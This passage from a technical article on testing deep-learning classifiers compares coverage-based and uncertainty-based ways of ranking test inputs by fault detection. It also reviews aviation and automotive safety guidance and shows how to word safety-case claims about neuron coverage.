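|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.6 | 0 |
| A | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

All three scores put the images in the same order, as they always do with only two classes, because the highest probability determines the other one. The ranking doesn't require access to the neurons, so it also works for an online service that returns probabilities.

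Testers can rank inputs by coverage in two ways. The total method ranks them by their individual coverage, highest first, and the additional method picks the input that adds the most new coverage at each step. Feng and colleagues found that the additional method soon runs out of inputs that add coverage. For a digit classifier with 258 neurons, 22 of the 10,000 test images were enough to reach the same neuron coverage (NC) as the whole set at a threshold of 0.75. *k*-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) with *k* = 1,000 needed more images to reach its maximum, but ranking the images took over nine hours, compared with less than half a second for DeepGini.

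### How well the rankings find failures

The usual measure of a ranking is the average percentage of faults detected, or APFD. If *n* is the number of inputs and *k* the number that fail, then

APFD = 1 − (sum of the failing inputs' positions) / (*k* × *n*) + 1 / (2 × *n*)

With ten inputs and two failures, a ranking that puts the failures first and third has an average percentage of faults detected (APFD) of 1 − 4/20 + 1/20 = 85%. A ranking that puts them ninth and tenth scores 10%, and random order averages 50%. APFD as used here counts each failing input as a separate fault, even if several failures have the same cause.

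Weiss and Tonella compared 39 ways of ranking test inputs: 24 used neuron-level coverage, ten used surprise adequacy (distance from the training data) and five used uncertainty. They covered four tasks, including film reviews classified by a transformer, and repeated every experiment with 100 separately trained models. Each cell below shows the APFD on ordinary inputs on the left and the APFD with half the inputs corrupted on the right.

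| Ranking by | Digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 photographs | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0.75 | 38.6%, 45.0% | 41.3%, 45.4% | 48.6%, 46.5% | 26.5%, 30.8% |
| Strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) | 51.3%, 70.4% | 49.7%, 59.6% | 50.3%, 49.9% | 51.3%, 50.0% |
| KMNC, *k* = 2 | 41.0%, 29.8% | 49.5%, 40.1% | 50.2%, 50.3% | 51.4%, 50.1% |
| Distance-based surprise | 92.5%, 69.7% | 76.7%, 71.5% | 61.2%, 57.9% | 66.2%, 65.2% |
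| DeepGini | 98.2%, 87.8% | 86.4%, 72.4% | 70.9%, 68.9% | 73.5%, 68.9% |
| 1 − highest probability | 98.2%, 88.1% | 86.4%, 72.3% | 70.8%, 68.8% | 73.5%, 68.9% |

Ordering tests by uncertainty worked best throughout, ordering by surprise usually came second, and ordering by neuron-level coverage was mostly no better than random. DeepGini had no significant advantage over using the highest probability. DeepGini took one to three seconds, compared with about 17 minutes for distance-based surprise on the image tasks.

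NC's 26.5% on film reviews is more informative than a score near 50% would have been, because reversing the ranking would give 73.5%, which is as good as DeepGini. The classifier evidently tended to fail on reviews that activated few neurons, and the coverage ranking put those last. Activations carry information about failures, but higher coverage isn't a reliable sign that an input is risky.

Weiss and Tonella also retrained the models on the inputs that each method ranked highest. On the mixed clothing set, randomly chosen inputs raised accuracy from 72.2% to 75.2%. Inputs chosen by DeepGini raised it 1.3 points more than random ones did, and inputs chosen by NC raised it 0.6 points less. Without the random baseline, every method would have seemed to help.

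*When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a newer comparison of 23 methods on six networks, including a vision transformer and two BERT text classifiers. It tests each network on ordinary, corrupted and adversarial inputs. Averaged over these 18 settings, the four simple uncertainty scores ranked between 5.8 and 6.7, and the coverage methods between 13.6 and 18.6. Several recent methods built specially for choosing tests did no better than the simple uncertainty scores. The group's own method, which combines confusion between classes with distance from the training data, came first with an average rank of 1.2. It needs the training data and the network's internal activations, and nobody outside the group has yet repeated the result.

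The comparison is probably unfair to surprise adequacy, which ranked between 12.6 and 17.4. Li, Chen and colleagues converted the surprise scores into coverage before ranking, and Weiss and Tonella had found that the raw scores often work better.

Adversarial images are the main weakness of choosing tests by uncertainty. Weiss and Tonella left them out because they expected such images to favour uncertainty unfairly. An attack that makes the smallest possible change leaves the right and wrong classes with similar probabilities, which makes the image easy to spot. But in the 2026 comparison, DeepGini scored between 49.6% and 51.6% on three of the four adversarial image sets, no better than chance, probably because some of the attacks kept changing the image until the network was confidently wrong. NC scored 63.5%, 54.9% and 69.4% on the same three sets, and beat every other method on the last.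 On the fourth set, NC scored 67.1% and DeepGini 84.3%.

A tester who suspects that someone has tampered with the inputs could therefore label some of the images with the highest NC as well as the most uncertain ones, but NC is too erratic to use alone. For the BERT model that classifies encyclopedia entries, NC scored between 25% and 29%, so it again ranked the failures last.

Neuron activations can also help to choose tests without any coverage criterion. Huang, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing*, alter each image slightly, measure how much the activations change, and select the images with the largest changes. They report that, on digits, 81.8% of the selected images were failures, about 20% better than the other methods they tried. In the 2026 comparison, however, the method had an average rank of 10.7, behind all the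 simple uncertainty scores.

### What the selected tests support

Labelling the most uncertain images gives the developers failures to study, but not a failure rate for normal use. If the classifier misreads 40 of the 1,500 most uncertain images, that 2.7% isn't a direct estimate of the rate, because the tester chose images that were likely to fail. If it misreads none of them, it may still misread others. Weiss and Tonella note that a classifier's probabilities usually understate the chance of a mistake, so some errors will be among the confident answers.

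Many images may also be uncertain for the same reason. Hundreds of them could be blurred 30s that look like 80s. The tester can reduce this problem by ranking the images by uncertainty and then choosing varied ones from the top of the list, since variety was a better guide to distinct faults than coverage was. DATIS, one of the newer methods in the 2026 comparison, also removes redundant images after ranking. This kind of ranking doesn't apply directly to networks that output a steering angle or free text, because they don't assign probabilities to a fixed list of classes.

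The tester might use 1,500 of the 2,000 labels left after the random sample on uncertain images and 500 on rare conditions. With 50 images for each of ten conditions, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 6% for any condition whose images all pass. That is a weak guarantee, but much better than the 18% bound that the random sample gave for night rain.

### Where coverage fits in

Measuring coverage adds little work, because the tester already has to run the images through the network and the calculation needs no labels. It can help find gaps in the suite.

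The most useful output is the list of uncovered neurons, particularly those that respond to some training images but to none of the tests. The tester can look at the training images that activate each one most. If several respond mainly to signs half hidden by snow, the test suite probably lacks such signs. A neuron that stays off for the training data too may be dead, and removing it might make the network smaller. Flight software engineers treat unexecuted code similarly, though the analogy is loose because no requirement specifies what a neuron should do.

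Testers can also reasonably use coverage to compare two candidate suites of equal size. If one has much lower coverage at the same settings, it may be narrow or unbalanced, as Ren and colleagues found with language models when they left out a class of texts. The tester should then look at the inputs, since the coverage figure doesn't show what is missing.

The evidence doesn't support using a coverage target to decide when to stop testing, or using coverage alone to choose which inputs to label. Testers also can't use coverage to compare the safety of two networks, because each network has its own neurons and so its own targets.

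### What standards and regulators ask for

ISO/IEC's technical report on testing AI systems, TR 29119-11 (2020), briefly presents neuron, threshold, sign-change, value-change, sign-sign and layer coverage, then discusses how effective these measures are at testing. The report "introduces white-box testing specifically for neural networks". In white-box testing, the tester can see inside the network. A technical report informs testers but doesn't set requirements, so a developer can't cite it as proof that a coverage figure is good enough.

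Aviation has the most detailed guidance on learned components, and it gives "coverage" a different meaning. EASA asks developers to define an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the component is supposed to work, such as ranges of visibility, altitude and runway type. Its concept paper then expects evidence on several points:

- "coverage of all requirements by test cases"
- "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set"
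- an evaluation of performance "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters"
- stable outputs throughout the ODD when inputs vary slightly, for example because of sensor noise

EASA's checklists for deciding whether verification is complete contain no item about neurons. The agency refers developers to existing software guidance for the software that runs the network, so engineers still have to measure that software's code coverage. The way they examine the learned behaviour has changed.

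Covering all pairs of conditions is the same idea that DeepCT applied to pairs of neurons, except that people choose and name the conditions. Ten parameters with four values each have more than a million combinations but only 720 pairs of values, and a few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair. A tester can also act immediately on a gap such as "no tests in fog at dusk", but not on an uncovered neuron.

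*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) divides EASA's demand into completeness and representativeness. Data are complete if they cover the combinations of conditions, and representative if those conditions occur in the proportions specified in the ODD. One set of tests can't easily be both, because complete data contain far more fog at dusk than a vehicle would normally meet. The tester's 500 images of rare conditions help with completeness, and the random 3,000 are representative. According to the paper, most existing work deals with completeness, and no published process yet satisfies both requirements.

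Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that classical structural coverage metrics "lose their discriminatory power" because a single test can reach 100%. This is true of code coverage and, in some networks, of neuron coverage at a threshold of 0, but not of neuron coverage at a strict threshold. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace* (2024) makes the more cautious claim that structural coverage "may not effectively capture all aspects of the model's behavior".

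Regulators have responded by limiting what learned components may do. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only applications with no learned parts in the two highest of its safety-critical levels. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides case by case. Its best-known example is a small network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, who make the decision. The company submitted the network's design and operating conditions, a description of its training data and process, and test results against its requirements. The FAA then agreed on a means of compliance for that function.

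Formal rules are still being developed. EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025 and planned a second for 2026, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). The industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard for aeronautical products that use machine learning. In August 2025, their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026.

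*RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) explains that, for cars, ISO 21448 covers failures of perception and decision-making that fall outside ISO 26262's model of random hardware faults. ISO 21448 would apply, for example, to a sign reader that mistakes an 80 for a 30 while every chip works correctly. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) notes that conventional safety standards have traditionally failed to deal with the peculiarities of machine learning. It builds on AMLAS, a framework for arguing that a learned component is safe. Under AMLAS, such an argument makes sense only in the context of the whole system and its surroundings. Neuron coverage lacks that context because it relates a set of images to a set of neurons and doesn't account for the road or the consequences of a mistake.

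### Wording the claims

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A coverage figure may appear in one as a record of how the team looked for gaps in its tests. Several tempting sentences go further than the evidence:

| Claim to avoid | Problem |
|---|---|
| "The tests covered 87% of the network's behaviour." | The figure counts neurons, and each neuron takes part in many behaviours. |
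| "Coverage is 100%, so further testing is unnecessary." | Two images can be enough to reach 100% in a small network. |
| "Coverage rose from 70% to 87%, so the network is more robust." | Adding tests doesn't change the network, and retraining on tests that raise coverage has not reliably made networks more robust. |
| "Neuron coverage meets the structural coverage requirement for flight software." | That requirement concerns the program's code and decisions. |

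A defensible version for the sign reader, with invented figures, might read as follows:

> The team drew 3,000 images at random from 3,000 separate trips in the intended operating area, and version 4 of the sign reader read all of them correctly. Its error rate on images from the same conditions is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. This figure does not apply to other cameras, regions or weather, or to signs that someone has altered on purpose. To search for failures, the team labelled the 1,500 of the remaining images on which the sign reader was least certain. It misread 41, which fall into six groups of similar images. The team left these 1,500 images out of the error rate estimate. The team also tested 50 images in each of ten rare conditions, and the sign reader read all of them correctly. Its error rate in each condition is below 6% with 95% confidence. The 5,000 images activated 3,480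 of 4,000 neurons (87%). The team treated each channel as one neuron and counted it as activated if its highest activation reached 25% of its training maximum. Of the other 520 neurons, 300 also stayed below this threshold on all training images. The remaining 220 responded mainly to snow-covered signs, and the vehicle does not operate in snow. The team used coverage to look for missing kinds of test, and it is not evidence of a low error rate, robustness or complete testing.
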